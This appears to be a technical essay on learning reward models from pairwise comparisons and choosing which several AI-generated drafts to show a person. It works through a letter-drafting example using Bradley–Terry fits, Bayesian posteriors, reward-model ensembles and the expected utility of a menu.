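# Offering a person several AI outputs to choose from when the reward was learned from pairwise comparisons

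## Background: learned rewards, single outputs and menus

Many AI systems learn what people want from pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs, such as two drafts of an email, and says which is better. From these answers the system fits a learned reward, a numerical score that estimates how good any output is for that person. Developers use learned rewards to train chatbots (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) and to pick among several outputs from a trained model. When picking among outputs, the system usually returns only the one with the highest score. It can instead show a menu of k outputs, from which a person, the chooser, picks one.

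The person cares about utility, which is how good an output really is for them. A system cannot observe utility directly and has to estimate it from answers to pairwise comparisons. The gap between the learned reward and utility, called the reward-model error, can be large when there are few answers. A menu lets the person make the final choice, and they may be able to tell which output is better for them.

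Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to draft a letter refusing her brother a loan. The assistant has ten of her earlier comparisons to work from, nearly all between versions of work emails. They fit two accounts of her taste about equally well, one in which she likes warmth and another in which she likes directness. The assistant first writes N outputs, called the candidate pool, which include a warm letter, a plain letter and a compromise. It must then select which of them to show her.

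### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The standard link between scores and answers is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues recount in their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). If r(a) and r(b) are the learned rewards of outputs a and b, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

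Suppose the warm version of an email scores 2.0 and the plain version 1.0. The difference is 1, so the probability that she picks the warm version is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), which is about 1/1.37, or 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Under this model, she sometimes picks the lower-scoring email, and does so more often when the scores are close.

Fitting infers the rewards from her answers by searching for the values that make those answers as probable as possible. In practice, the system maximises the sum of the logarithms of the answers' probabilities. If she picked the warm email, the comparison contributes ln 0.73, or −0.31, to the sum. If she had picked the plain one, it would contribute ln 0.27, or −1.31, and the fit would push the plain email's score up and the warm email's score down.

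When people compare items from a fixed list, such as tennis players, each item can have its own score. A newly written letter has no past comparisons from which to estimate a score, so developers make r a function, usually a neural network, that takes the request and the text and returns a number. If all users share one function, their opposite preferences cancel out. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026), one user prefers a formal reply and another a casual one, so the shared reward scores the two replies about equally and satisfies neither user. But training a separate network for each person would take far more comparisons than anyone provides. In PRISM, a dataset that Lee and colleagues use, the average user has 5.7 conversations.

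Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learn a few base reward functions from many people and treat each new person's reward as a weighted sum of them. They then only need to estimate the weights, and ten answers from the person can be enough for a usable guess. In their test with real users, the personalised responses won 67% of the time against the default answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. This is a clear gain on average, but the personal reward did not help on many individual answers.

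### What comparisons settle and what they leave open

The formula depends only on the difference r(a) − r(b), so adding 5 to every score changes no probability, and comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Statisticians set zero by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for instance, makes the scores sum to zero. The choice doesn't matter when choosing among drafts of one letter, since the ranking stays the same. But a high reward is no evidence that a draft is good in absolute terms, because every draft in the pool may be bad.

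Even the differences between learned rewards depend on more than the person's answers. Each answer gives the direction of a preference but not its strength. If someone chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, an example from *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), we can't tell which preference is stronger. A Bradley–Terry fit infers strength indirectly, from how consistently one kind of output beats another and from what the network carries over between similar pairs. *ResponseRank* tested this on simulated choosers whose true utilities were known. With 50 training comparisons from a chooser who never made a mistake, the sizes of the fitted reward differences correlated with the sizes of the true utility differences at 0.53, where 1 would be perfect.

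*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) divides the rewards in the model by a temperature, a number for how erratic the person's answers are. Doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves every probability unchanged, so the same data could come from a careful person with mild preferences or a careless person with strong ones. The formula above avoids this ambiguity only by fixing the temperature at 1.

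The learned reward also scores outputs unlike any that the person compared. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a dataset in which people compare poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code. The fitted reward still assigns a number to both a poem and a program, though the data give no basis for comparing the two. The letter to her brother is a similar case, because the network scores every draft even though her ten answers about work emails carry little information about how she wants to speak to her family.

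If a person prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, as in rock–paper–scissors, no set of rewards can reproduce her choices. Fang and colleagues express this restriction by counting free parameters. Ten drafts make 45 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but a Bradley–Terry model has only nine free parameters to fit them all.

### One estimate or a spread of them

A fit of this kind returns a single reward function, a point estimate. With few answers, an item can win every comparison and get an infinite score, because the likelihood keeps rising as the score does. A penalty on large scores fixes this, but not the more serious defect that a point estimate keeps no record of the other reward functions that fit the answers nearly as well. Lee and colleagues contrast a user whose choices all favour one style with a user whose choices spread over several; a point estimate treats both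 as equally certain.

Bayesian methods keep track of multiple possible utility functions. The system starts from a prior, which gives each function a probability before the person answers any questions. It multiplies each function's prior probability by the probability of the person's answers under that function, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. Suppose the two accounts of the woman's taste are equally probable after her first nine answers, and in the tenth she picks the warmer of two emails. If that email's utility is 0.4 higher than the other's on the warm account and 0.4 lower on the plain account, the Bradley–Terry formula gives her answer a probability of 60% on the first and 40% on the second. Because the two accounts were equally probable before this answer, their posterior probabilities are also 60% and 40%. Real posteriors cover a continuum of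 functions, and systems have to approximate them, often by sampling. The functions that keep a non-negligible probability are the plausible utilities.

The expected utility of a draft is its utility averaged over the posterior. Regret is the utility of the best available draft minus the utility of the draft she gets. With some invented utilities for the three letters, the sums look like this:

| Draft | Utility if she values warmth (60%) | Utility if she values plainness (40%) | Expected utility | Expected regret |
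|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Plain | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Compromise | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The draft with the highest expected utility always has the lowest expected regret, as Viappiani and Boutilier note in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020), a study of systems that recommend several items at once. Regret is the utility of the best available draft minus the utility of the draft the system returns. The first term is the same whichever draft is returned, so ranking drafts from lowest to highest expected regret gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest expected utility.

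A system that kept only the more probable account would send the warm letter, with a 40% chance of 3 points of regret. If it kept the whole posterior, it would send the compromise instead.

### Why a posterior still gives one output

The expected-utility column can be computed another way. Let the two utility columns stand for the amount of warmth and the amount of plainness in each draft. Now average the two accounts of her taste before looking at any letter, which gives a single reward with a weight of 0.6 on warmth and 0.4 on plainness. Scored with that reward, the compromise gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.0, the warm letter 1.8 and the plain letter 1.2, exactly as before. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, write the identity for any utility that is a weighted sum of features. If x is the list of a draft's features and w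 the list of unknown weights, then

E[x · w] = x · E[w]

where E is the average over the posterior. Weighted sums are only the convenient case. For any form of utility, one can define an averaged reward as the mean of u(x) over the posterior, output by output, and the output that maximises expected utility is the one that maximises this averaged reward.

The result also holds for policies, which are rules for acting in each situation. Ramachandran and Amir proved in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that the policy with the best average performance over a distribution of rewards is the optimal policy for the mean reward. Their proof works because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends the proof from finite lists of situations to general spaces, provided total rewards stay bounded.

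A posterior alone does not produce a menu. However wide it is, maximising expected utility for one output averages it into a single reward, which has one top draft unless there is a tie. Because of this averaging, a woman known for certain to give warmth a weight of 0.6 and plainness 0.4 would receive the same compromise as the woman in the example, who wants one or the other and whose letter falls a point short either way.

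Viappiani and Boutilier also study minimax regret, a more cautious rule that does not use the probabilities and minimises the largest regret possible under any plausible utility. This rule does not help, because it also selects a single letter, the compromise, whose largest regret is 1, compared with 3 for each of the others.

The ambiguity about scale also affects the averaged reward. Shifting the zero point of either account adds the same constant to every draft's average and leaves the ranking unchanged, but rescaling one account can change the ranking. If the utilities on the plain account were four times as large, the plain letter would come first, with 4.8 against 4.4 for the compromise.

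### Returning, asking or showing

The assistant can put the same posterior to three different uses. It can return the compromise at once, for an expected utility of 2.0.

The assistant can ask a question first. Decision theorists measure the value of a question by its expected value of information, the expected improvement in the output after the answer. A question that settled for certain which account is true would let the assistant send the right letter and raise her utility from 2.0 to 3.0, so it is worth asking if the bother lowers her utility by less than 1 point. Shenfeld and colleagues' system asks a new user 10 to 20 questions, each time selecting the pair of responses for which its prediction is most uncertain, and then generates a single response to suit the estimated weights.

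It can instead show her the warm letter and the plain letter side by side and let her choose. If she recognises the better one, she again ends up with 3.0. This menu does not include the compromise, which is the best single output.

A question and a menu can look identical on a screen, and Viappiani and Boutilier treat any set of options as able to serve as either. They differ in who makes the final choice. After the user answers a question, the system updates its posterior and chooses a letter from the pool, so any remaining errors in its estimates can still affect which letter she gets. With a menu, she gets the letter she picks, which Viappiani and Boutilier describe as leaving the user to resolve some of the remaining uncertainty.

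She can resolve it only among the options in front of her, though, and those depend on the learned reward or the posterior. So the first question about menus is when, if ever, they hedge against reward-model error better than a single output does. Offering two letters helps if her real taste is close to one of the two accounts. If she wants something that neither account includes, such as a letter that leaves the money out and asks after the children, both letters may fail. Picking the top-scoring drafts from a large pool also tends to favour those with mistakenly high scores, and a menu chosen using the same scores can have the same problem.

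The second question is what happens when the chooser is less reliable than the figure of 3.0 requires, or when her preferences change. She may misjudge the letters because she is tired, or lean towards the one the assistant lists first. A third draft may change how the other two look to her. After sending the plain letter, she may come to like plain letters more. Viappiani and Boutilier allow for random error in the user's choices, and they call the assumption of a true underlying utility a methodological convenience, since research in behavioural economics suggests that people often construct some of their preferences while deciding. If the woman works out what she wants to tell her brother only by reading the two drafts, she had no settled utility for the ten comparisons to reveal, and the value of the menu depends partly on how reading it affects her.

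## From pairwise comparisons to a range of plausible utilities

A system can plan a menu only around tastes that have some probability under its posterior, so how it infers a range of plausible utilities from comparisons limits the menus it can offer.

### Weights on features

The simplest method treats utility as a weighted sum of an output's features and computes a posterior over the weights. Vendrov and colleagues base their prior over the weights on earlier users. They represent the posterior by a sample of weight vectors, each describing one possible person's preferences.

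Suppose the sample contains three vectors, equally probable at first, and the woman compares pairs of emails. In each pair, one email is a unit warmer and a unit less plain than the other. She picks the warmer one every time.

| Weights (warmth, plainness) | Chance of picking the warmer email | Probability after one answer | After five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 73% | 49% | 86% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 33% | 13% |
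| (0, 1) | 27% | 18% | 0.6% |

Five answers have almost ruled out a taste for plainness alone. But more answers can't add a taste that the features don't describe. If she cares whether the letter asks after her brother's children and no feature records this, no vector in the sample will reflect it.

The method needs little computation because scoring an output under one vector takes only a weighted sum. With 500 sampled vectors and a million books, the fastest algorithm that Vendrov and colleagues timed chose a pair to show in about a second on a 12-core workstation.

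Letters don't come with a list of features, but a language model can supply one. Its internal summary of a text, called an embedding, is a long list of numbers. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to attach uncertainty to reward models, includes a Bayesian linear head, which is a weighted sum of the embedding with a posterior over the weights. The method finds the best-fitting weights and places a bell-shaped distribution around them (a Laplace approximation). Its width depends on the matrix

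H = λI + Σ s · d dᵀ

where the sum runs over the comparisons, d is the difference between the two embeddings, λ is the tightness of the prior, I is the identity matrix, and s is p(1 − p), with p the predicted chance of the answer. Close calls therefore count most. If z is the difference between the embeddings of two drafts, the standard deviation of their estimated utility difference is √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

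For example, suppose λ is 1 and a person makes ten close calls between emails that differ only by one unit of warmth. Each call adds 0.25 to the entry for warmth, so the entry rises from 1 to 3.5 and the standard deviation for warmth falls from 1 to 0.53. The standard deviation stays at 1 for anything that did not vary between the emails, such as mentions of family.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the choice of which pairs to ask about should depend on where the interval of plausible utility differences lies, as well as how wide it is. An interval from 1 to 5 is wide, but the first draft is better throughout it. An interval from −0.2 to 0.3 is narrow but includes zero, so either draft could be better. The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to offer both drafts, although a mistake about which is better matters little when the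 difference is that small.

### Gaussian processes

A weighted sum makes utility rise or fall steadily with each feature, so it cannot represent a preference for moderate warmth unless someone adds a feature for it. A Gaussian process avoids this by putting a probability distribution over whole utility functions. It uses a kernel, a formula for how closely the utilities of two outputs should vary together given how similar the outputs are. A comparison between two emails therefore changes the estimates a lot for similar emails and hardly at all for very different texts. The time needed for the exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of data points, so large systems approximate it.

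Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, put an approximate Gaussian process on top of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. The model reads the request and both responses together and produces one embedding for the pair. Fixed random cosine functions turn this embedding into a list of features, φ, and a weighted sum of the features gives an estimated utility difference, g. After training, one more pass over the data builds a covariance matrix, Σ, much as the linear head builds H⁻¹. The final output is

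g / u, where u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

and λ is here a scaling factor. For a pair unlike the training pairs, u is large and the prediction moves towards 50%. The extra layer barely affected accuracy, which went from 87.7% to 87.3% on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with known better responses. It also needs only one run of the model per pair.

This design is inconvenient for building menus because it produces a separate result for each pair of drafts, and 100 drafts make 9,900 ordered pairs. The results also may not fit any single ranking, so they do not directly supply complete utility functions, each of which a system could use to pick a best draft.

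### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting points. Each member scores every draft, so each can serve as one plausible utility. Where the data provide little information, the members tend to stay near their different starting points and disagree. *RewardUQ* strengthens this effect with a penalty for moving far from those points.

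The memory an ensemble needs depends on how much its members share. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten separate reward models, each built on a two-billion-parameter model, take up about 90 GB. Ten heads on one shared copy take up 9.34 GB and have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. *RewardUQ* tests 20 small heads on a frozen model, and also eight sets of low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the weights throughout the model. Another option, Monte Carlo dropout, trains one model and runs its final layer 20 times with different random parts switched off.

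The arbitrary zero point of a learned reward can distort the measured spread. Suppose one member scores the warm and plain letters 2 and 1, and another scores them 12 and 11. Both score the warm letter one point higher, so they agree completely about how the letters compare, yet the standard deviation of each letter's score is about 7. Xu and colleagues work with pairs for this reason. *RewardUQ* instead adds a penalty that pulls the scores towards zero.

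Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give each output an interval without using an ensemble. They train one model to predict quantiles of the reward, then use held-out examples to set how wide the intervals must be to contain a chosen share of the observed rewards. This requires numerical scores rather than comparisons, and the guarantee covers only outputs that resemble the held-out ones. Separate intervals also don't show how the utilities of two outputs are related, which affects whether offering both is useful. Suppose the warm letter and the plain letter each have a utility between 0 and 3. The woman may love one and dislike the other, so that she gains from seeing both, or she may like them equally and gain nothing. The intervals are the same in both cases, but an ensemble can distinguish them because each member scores both letters.

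### Does the uncertainty predict errors?

*RewardUQ* trained its models on three preference datasets of roughly 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies mostly stayed below 10 percentage points. No method was best throughout, and the starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Heads on a frozen model did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons.

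A reward model can be well calibrated in this way without its uncertainty helping to locate its errors. For example, a model that assigned 70% confidence to every pair and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated. In a more direct test by Xu and colleagues, the uncertainty did help locate errors. They sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger and slower language model, and compared this with sending the same number of random pairs. Sending 9.2% of RewardBench pairs raised accuracy from 87.3% to 89.2%, against 87.5% for random pairs. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark that tests whether style misleads the reward model, sending 44% raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, against 77.1% for random pairs.

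The system also missed many of the reward model's errors. On the hard part of RM-Bench, the reward model was right 44.9% of the time, worse than chance. Sending the most uncertain 44% of all pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 65.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 alone reached 78.9%. The gap must come from pairs that the system did not send, where the reward model's uncertainty was comparatively low.

Results for ensembles are mixed. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) used a simulation in which a "gold" reward model stood in for true utility. Disagreement between two reward models trained from different random seeds had a correlation of only −0.05 with the gold score on ordinary responses, though very high disagreement helped identify bad ones. This tests whether disagreement predicts low quality, not whether it predicts error. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) found that two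 earlier methods, BTE and BRME, gave nearly the same uncertainty on five specialised datasets outside their training domain as on chat. That paper proposes a competing method, so its choice of tests may favour its own. Still, I expect low uncertainty to be less reliable as a reassurance than high uncertainty is as a warning.

### Errors that every member shares

The reward from ensemble member i is u + b + eᵢ, where u is the true utility, b is an error common to all members and eᵢ is the member's own error. The difference between two members' rewards is eᵢ − eⱼ, because b cancels. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore concludes that low disagreement shows only that the members are consistent with each other. If the shared error adds 2 points to every member's reward for a long letter and those rewards differ by only 0.3, the letter's true utility lies well outside their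 range.

Adding members to the ensemble does not remove a bias they share. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that a language model trained on the average of n independently drawn rewards approaches the performance of one trained on the average of infinitely many, at a rate of 1/√n. The members' errors cancel as n grows if that limiting average is the true utility, but a shared bias stays in the average and training converges on it.

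Members built on the same pretrained model are likely to share such errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) compared ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles that differed only in the final fine-tuning. The ensembles with different pretraining generalised better, but all their members still made some of the same mistakes. They also take far more compute, since each member needs its own pretrained model. The design with ten heads on one model takes much less compute but lacks this source of variety.

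### One person's taste and many people's

A reward fitted to many people's answers has another problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that the pooled answers generally do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula, even if each person's answers follow it exactly. Suppose half the annotators give three drafts utilities of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. Then 69% of answers favour the first draft over the second, 69% favour the second over the third, and 74% favour the first over the third. A Bradley–Terry model that matches the first two figures predicts 83% for the last. More data will not remove the misfit. It will only narrow the posterior around the closest Bradley–Terry reward, which in this example matches neither group's utilities.

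Pooling also mixes up uncertainty about the population's preferences with uncertainty about one person's, and the two must be kept separate when building a menu. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the warm letter and 40% the plain one. After 10,000 comparisons, the system can estimate the 60% figure to within about one percentage point. But if the woman is a typical member of this population and has answered nothing herself, there is still a 40% chance that she prefers the plain letter. More comparisons from other people would make the 60% figure more precise, but only information about her can change the 40% chance.

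An ensemble trained on the pooled data with different random seeds describes the uncertainty about the pooled reward. Nearly all its members would score the warm letter highest, so a menu made of each member's top-scoring letter could be several warm letters. She needs a range of utilities that covers the different preferences she might have, updated on her own answers. The range can also be too wide. If she has already given a hundred consistent answers, disagreement among strangers is weak evidence of what she prefers, and a menu that reflects it wastes space.

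### Matching the annotators' votes

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents disagreement between people with an ensemble of k reward functions whose weights add up to 1. For any two responses, the total weight of the rewards that score the first one higher should be close to the share of annotators who prefer it. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between these two numbers averages at most ε over requests and pairs of responses. With the two letters, a reward with weight 0.6 that favours warmth and one with weight 0.4 that favours plainness match the annotators exactly.

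Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfect match unless P = NP, even for a single request with every share known. But a small ensemble, with size proportional to 1/ε, is enough for an approximate match. To see why, suppose we could copy the true rewards of k randomly chosen annotators. The expected squared error on a pair with share p would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). For eight annotators, this bound is about 0.03, which corresponds to a typical gap of at most 18 percentage points.

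In practice, the method trains the rewards one after another. The first model learns to predict the annotators' shares. For each pair, the system then subtracts the ensemble's share from the observed share, trains the next model on the difference, and refits all the weights. If the first reward favours the warm letter, the ensemble's share for that letter is 100% while the annotators' is 60%, so the difference of −40 points pushes the next reward towards the plain letter. Each reward requires one more fine-tuning run. The method also needs several annotators per pair, but many datasets keep only the majority's answer.

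They tested ensembles of up to eight rewards, all built on Llama-3-8B, on four datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Annotators per pair | Average size of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 (simulated by models) | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

On all four, two to four rewards matched the shares on new requests better than any single reward could, and the gains levelled off at around six. The comparison slightly favours the ensemble, because it treats the single reward as predicting 100% for one response. On a 60–40 pair, its squared error is then at least 0.16, whereas a Bradley–Terry model could predict 60% directly. But that model could not supply a second ranking from which to pick a different letter. The rewards in these ensembles ranked new responses differently from one another,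 though they all started from the same model and so may share its errors.

Some members could represent extreme views that hardly anyone holds. Halpern and colleagues prove that one can remove outliers with a limited loss of calibration, where an outlier is a reward that disagrees with a random annotator much more often than the best single reward does. The guarantee is weak for contested questions. On MultiPref, even the best single reward disagrees with a random annotator about 37% of the time, so a cutoff at three times that rate is above 100% and excludes nothing.

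More fundamentally, the shares do not determine which rankings people hold. Suppose half of a population ranks the letters warm, compromise, plain, and the other half ranks them in the reverse order. In a second population, half ranks them compromise, warm, plain, and the other half the reverse. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but nobody in the first ranks the compromise first, while half the people in the second do. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the number of people who would put each response first in a larger set cannot be recovered from pairs alone, and suggest collecting rankings or choices from longer lists.

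### Combining different people's rewards

If a system must give everyone the same response, it has to combine their rewards. Shirali and colleagues asked which ways of combining them produce the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with the preference data. They proved that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum plus a constant does.

Much of this happens because choices don't fix the zero point of each type's utilities. Suppose one type of person gives the warm, compromise and plain letters utilities of 3, 2 and 0, and another type gives them 0, 2 and 3. A rule that maximises the utility of the worse-off type selects the compromise. Adding 10 to all of the first type's utilities changes none of that type's choices, but the second type is now always worse off, so the same rule selects the plain letter. The average ranks the letters the same way before and after. Shirali and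 colleagues therefore favour the average, with equal weights so that no one counts for more than anyone else. The result assumes that the link between utility and choice is known and the same for every type. If some types answer more erratically than others, the scale of their utilities is also undetermined, and the average's ranking can change with the scale chosen.

Nobody can learn this average from anonymous comparisons. With enough data, a standard fit instead ranks responses by their Borda count, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a random alternative. In one of their examples, one type of annotator strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The average utility is 1.33 for short and long summaries and 1 for medium ones, but the medium summary has the highest Borda count. The Borda count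 also depends on which alternatives the annotators saw. In another example, raising the share of a third response in the data from 2% to 4% changed which response came first. Knowing which answers came from the same person helps, and Shirali and colleagues get a better approximation from just two answers per annotator.

A menu avoids part of this difficulty because, if each person takes their favourite from it, adding 10 to one type's utilities raises the average result of every menu by the same amount without changing their ranking. But the best menu still depends on which people exist. Showing the warm and plain letters gives everyone in the first 50–50 population their favourite, while the second population needs the compromise and the plain letter. The two populations cannot be distinguished using anonymous pairwise data.

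## What a menu is worth when the chooser recognises the best option

Once a system has a posterior over utilities, it can put a value on any menu before showing it. Suppose the chooser always picks the option that is best for her. Under any one utility function, the menu is then worth as much as its best option. The system doesn't know which utility function is hers, so it averages this figure over the posterior. The result is the expected utility of selection (EUS) for a chooser who makes no errors:

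EUS(S) = E[ max u(x) ], with the maximum taken over the options x in the menu S

E is again the average over the posterior. To find the single best output, a system averages each output's utility and then takes the maximum, whereas EUS takes the maximum before averaging. The order matters because the system must choose a single output without knowing the utility function, while the chooser knows what she likes when she picks.

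The woman's letter is again the example, with four drafts and utilities from 0 to 1. A is a warm letter, B is a plain one, C is a compromise, and D is the same compromise with a clumsier last line. The two accounts of her taste are equally likely.

| Draft | Utility if she values warmth | Utility if she values plainness | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
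| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

A system that returns one draft sends C, for an expected utility of 0.6. If a system shows her both A and B instead, she picks A if she values warmth and B if she values plainness. Her utility is 1 either way, so the menu's EUS is 1.0.

### When a menu adds something

Under any one utility function, the best option on a menu is at least as good as any other option. Averaging over utility functions preserves this inequality, so a menu's EUS is never below the highest expected utility of any single option on it.

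The same inequality holds under the woman's true utility, even if the posterior is badly wrong. If C is on the menu and she picks correctly, she does at least as well as if the system had sent her C. But the guarantee covers only drafts on the menu. A menu of A and a near copy of A is worth about 0.5, less than C alone. A system that searches for the best menu of a given size won't choose one it estimates to be worth less than C alone, since it could always include C.

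A menu's gain over its best member is the average, over the posterior, of the difference between the highest utility on the menu and that member's utility. This difference is never negative, so a menu adds nothing exactly when one of its options is the best under every plausible utility. Wide uncertainty is not enough to produce a gain. Suppose one draft is worth 1 under one plausible utility and 0.2 under another, and a second draft is worth 0.5 and 0.1. The system can't predict how much the chooser will like either draft, but she would pick the first one in both cases.

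For a menu of two, the value splits into two parts. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them, so

EUS({x, y}) = (E[u(x)] + E[u(y)]) / 2 + E|u(x) − u(y)| / 2

The first term measures how good the two options are on average, and the second measures how far apart their utilities are. The terms are 0.5 and 0.5 for A and B, and 0.59 and 0.01 for C and D.

The second term is also larger when drafts differ in features whose value the comparisons left uncertain, so a good menu varies those features. If two drafts have the same expected utility, and the posterior for their utility difference is bell-shaped with standard deviation s, the term is about 0.4s. In the earlier example of ten close calls between emails, s was 0.53 for a one-unit difference in warmth and 1 for a one-unit difference in mentions of family. Showing two equally promising drafts would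 therefore gain about 0.21 if they differed by one unit of warmth and about 0.40 if they differed by one unit in mentions of family.

The gain also depends on how evenly the posterior is split. Let p be the probability that she values warmth. Then A has an expected utility of p, B has 1 − p and C has 0.6, so the single best output is A when p is above 0.6, B when it is below 0.4, and C in between. A menu of A and B is worth 1.0 whatever p is. Its advantage over the single best output is 0.4 when p is 0.5 and 0.1 when p is 0.9, so offering a choice adds less as the system learns more about the person.

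No menu from this pool can be worth more than 1.0, because A and B already include the best draft under each plausible utility. A menu that includes all of these drafts is the best one, however the probabilities are divided. It stays the best if one account's utilities are rescaled, although rescaling can change which single output is best.

### Why the highest scores make a poor list

An obvious way to fill a menu of two is to take the two drafts with the highest expected utility, C and D.

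| Menu | Utility obtained if she values warmth | Utility obtained if she values plainness | EUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| A and D | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| B and D | 0.58 | 1 | 0.79 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| B and C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The top-scoring pair, C and D, is the worst of the six. The chooser never picks D, so the pair is worth no more than C alone. The two drafts with the lowest scores make the best pair.

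Viappiani and Boutilier write EUS in a second form that helps explain this. Each option contributes the probability that the chooser picks it multiplied by its expected utility in the cases where she does, and EUS is the sum of these contributions. An option's value in the cases where she rejects it has no effect. A has an expected utility of only 0.5 because it is worthless if she values plainness, but in that case she picks B. When she picks A, it is worth 1. C scores well as a single output because it is tolerable either way, which protects her if the system guesses wrong. She has little need for that protection when she chooses for herself.

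Pairing C with its best partner doesn't solve the problem either, since that pair is worth 0.8. A system that always shows its single best output plus one alternative cannot offer A and B.

Longer menus can make the loss much larger. Suppose there are ten equally likely tastes. Each taste has a specialist draft worth 1 to someone with that taste and 0 to anyone else, so its expected utility is 0.1. Ten general drafts are each worth 0.11 to everyone. The general drafts have the ten highest scores, and a menu of them is worth 0.11. A menu of the ten specialist drafts is worth 1, about nine times as much.

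Kleinberg and Raghu (2015), in *Team Performance with Test Scores*, study the same formula in hiring, where a team's result is the best that any one member produces. They show that picking the k candidates with the highest average performance can be worse than picking the best team by a factor of k. If utilities are never negative, the factor can't be larger than k. The highest utility on a menu is at most the sum of the utilities on it, so the best menu's EUS is at most k times the expected utility of the best single output. The top-k list contains that output, so its EUS is at least that output's expected utility.

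*Hitting the High Notes* (Mehta, Nadav and colleagues, 2020) includes, as one application, a search engine that returns k results for a person to pick from. In its numerical example, ten candidates always score 1.1, and ten others score 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The reliable candidates have the higher average, 1.1 against 1.0, but the expected maximum of all ten is also 1.1. The chance that all ten risky candidates score 0 is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so their expected maximum is over 6.5.

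A different score for each draft can repair the list in this example. Kleinberg and Raghu propose scoring a candidate's potential, the expected best result of k independent attempts by that candidate. With k = 2, A fails both attempts a quarter of the time, so its potential is 0.75, as is B's. C's potential is still 0.6, so ranking by potential selects A and B. Kleinberg and Raghu prove that this rule gets within a constant factor of the best team, whatever the team's size.

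The proof requires the candidates' results to be independent, but under a posterior, the utilities of similar drafts rise and fall together. Suppose the pool has a second warm letter that is just as good as A, and the plain letter is slightly weaker, worth 0 when the warm letters succeed and 0.9 when they fail. The two warm letters have a potential of 0.75 each and the plain one 0.675, so the rule shows two warm letters, for an EUS of 0.5. Showing one warm letter and the plain one would give 0.95. Any score computed from one draft at a time has this defect, because it doesn't measure whether two drafts succeed in the same cases. Mehta and colleagues report a proof by Kleinberg and Raghu that, even for independent candidates, no such score can guarantee more than 8/9 of the best team's value.

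Viappiani and Boutilier show that a top-k list is optimal if the chooser picks at random. Each menu is then worth the average of its members' expected utilities, which is 0.59 for {C, D} and 0.5 for {A, B}. They conclude that listing the top k items amounts to assuming a random pick. Ranking by expected utility is also right if the person uses everything on the list and the benefits add up, as might happen with a playlist.

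Variety among the options helps here only if they differ in utility. Viappiani and Boutilier contrast this with recommender systems that seek products with different attributes without reference to what the user may want. Showing two letters adds nothing if they have the same utility on every account of what the chooser wants, even if every sentence differs. A difference of only the words "perhaps next year" can matter, because those words could decide which letter the chooser sends.

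### Diminishing returns

A draft adds less to a menu that already has good alternatives. Draft C is worth 0.6 on its own. Adding it to a menu that contains only A raises the EUS by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8. Adding it to a menu that contains both A and B leaves the EUS unchanged.

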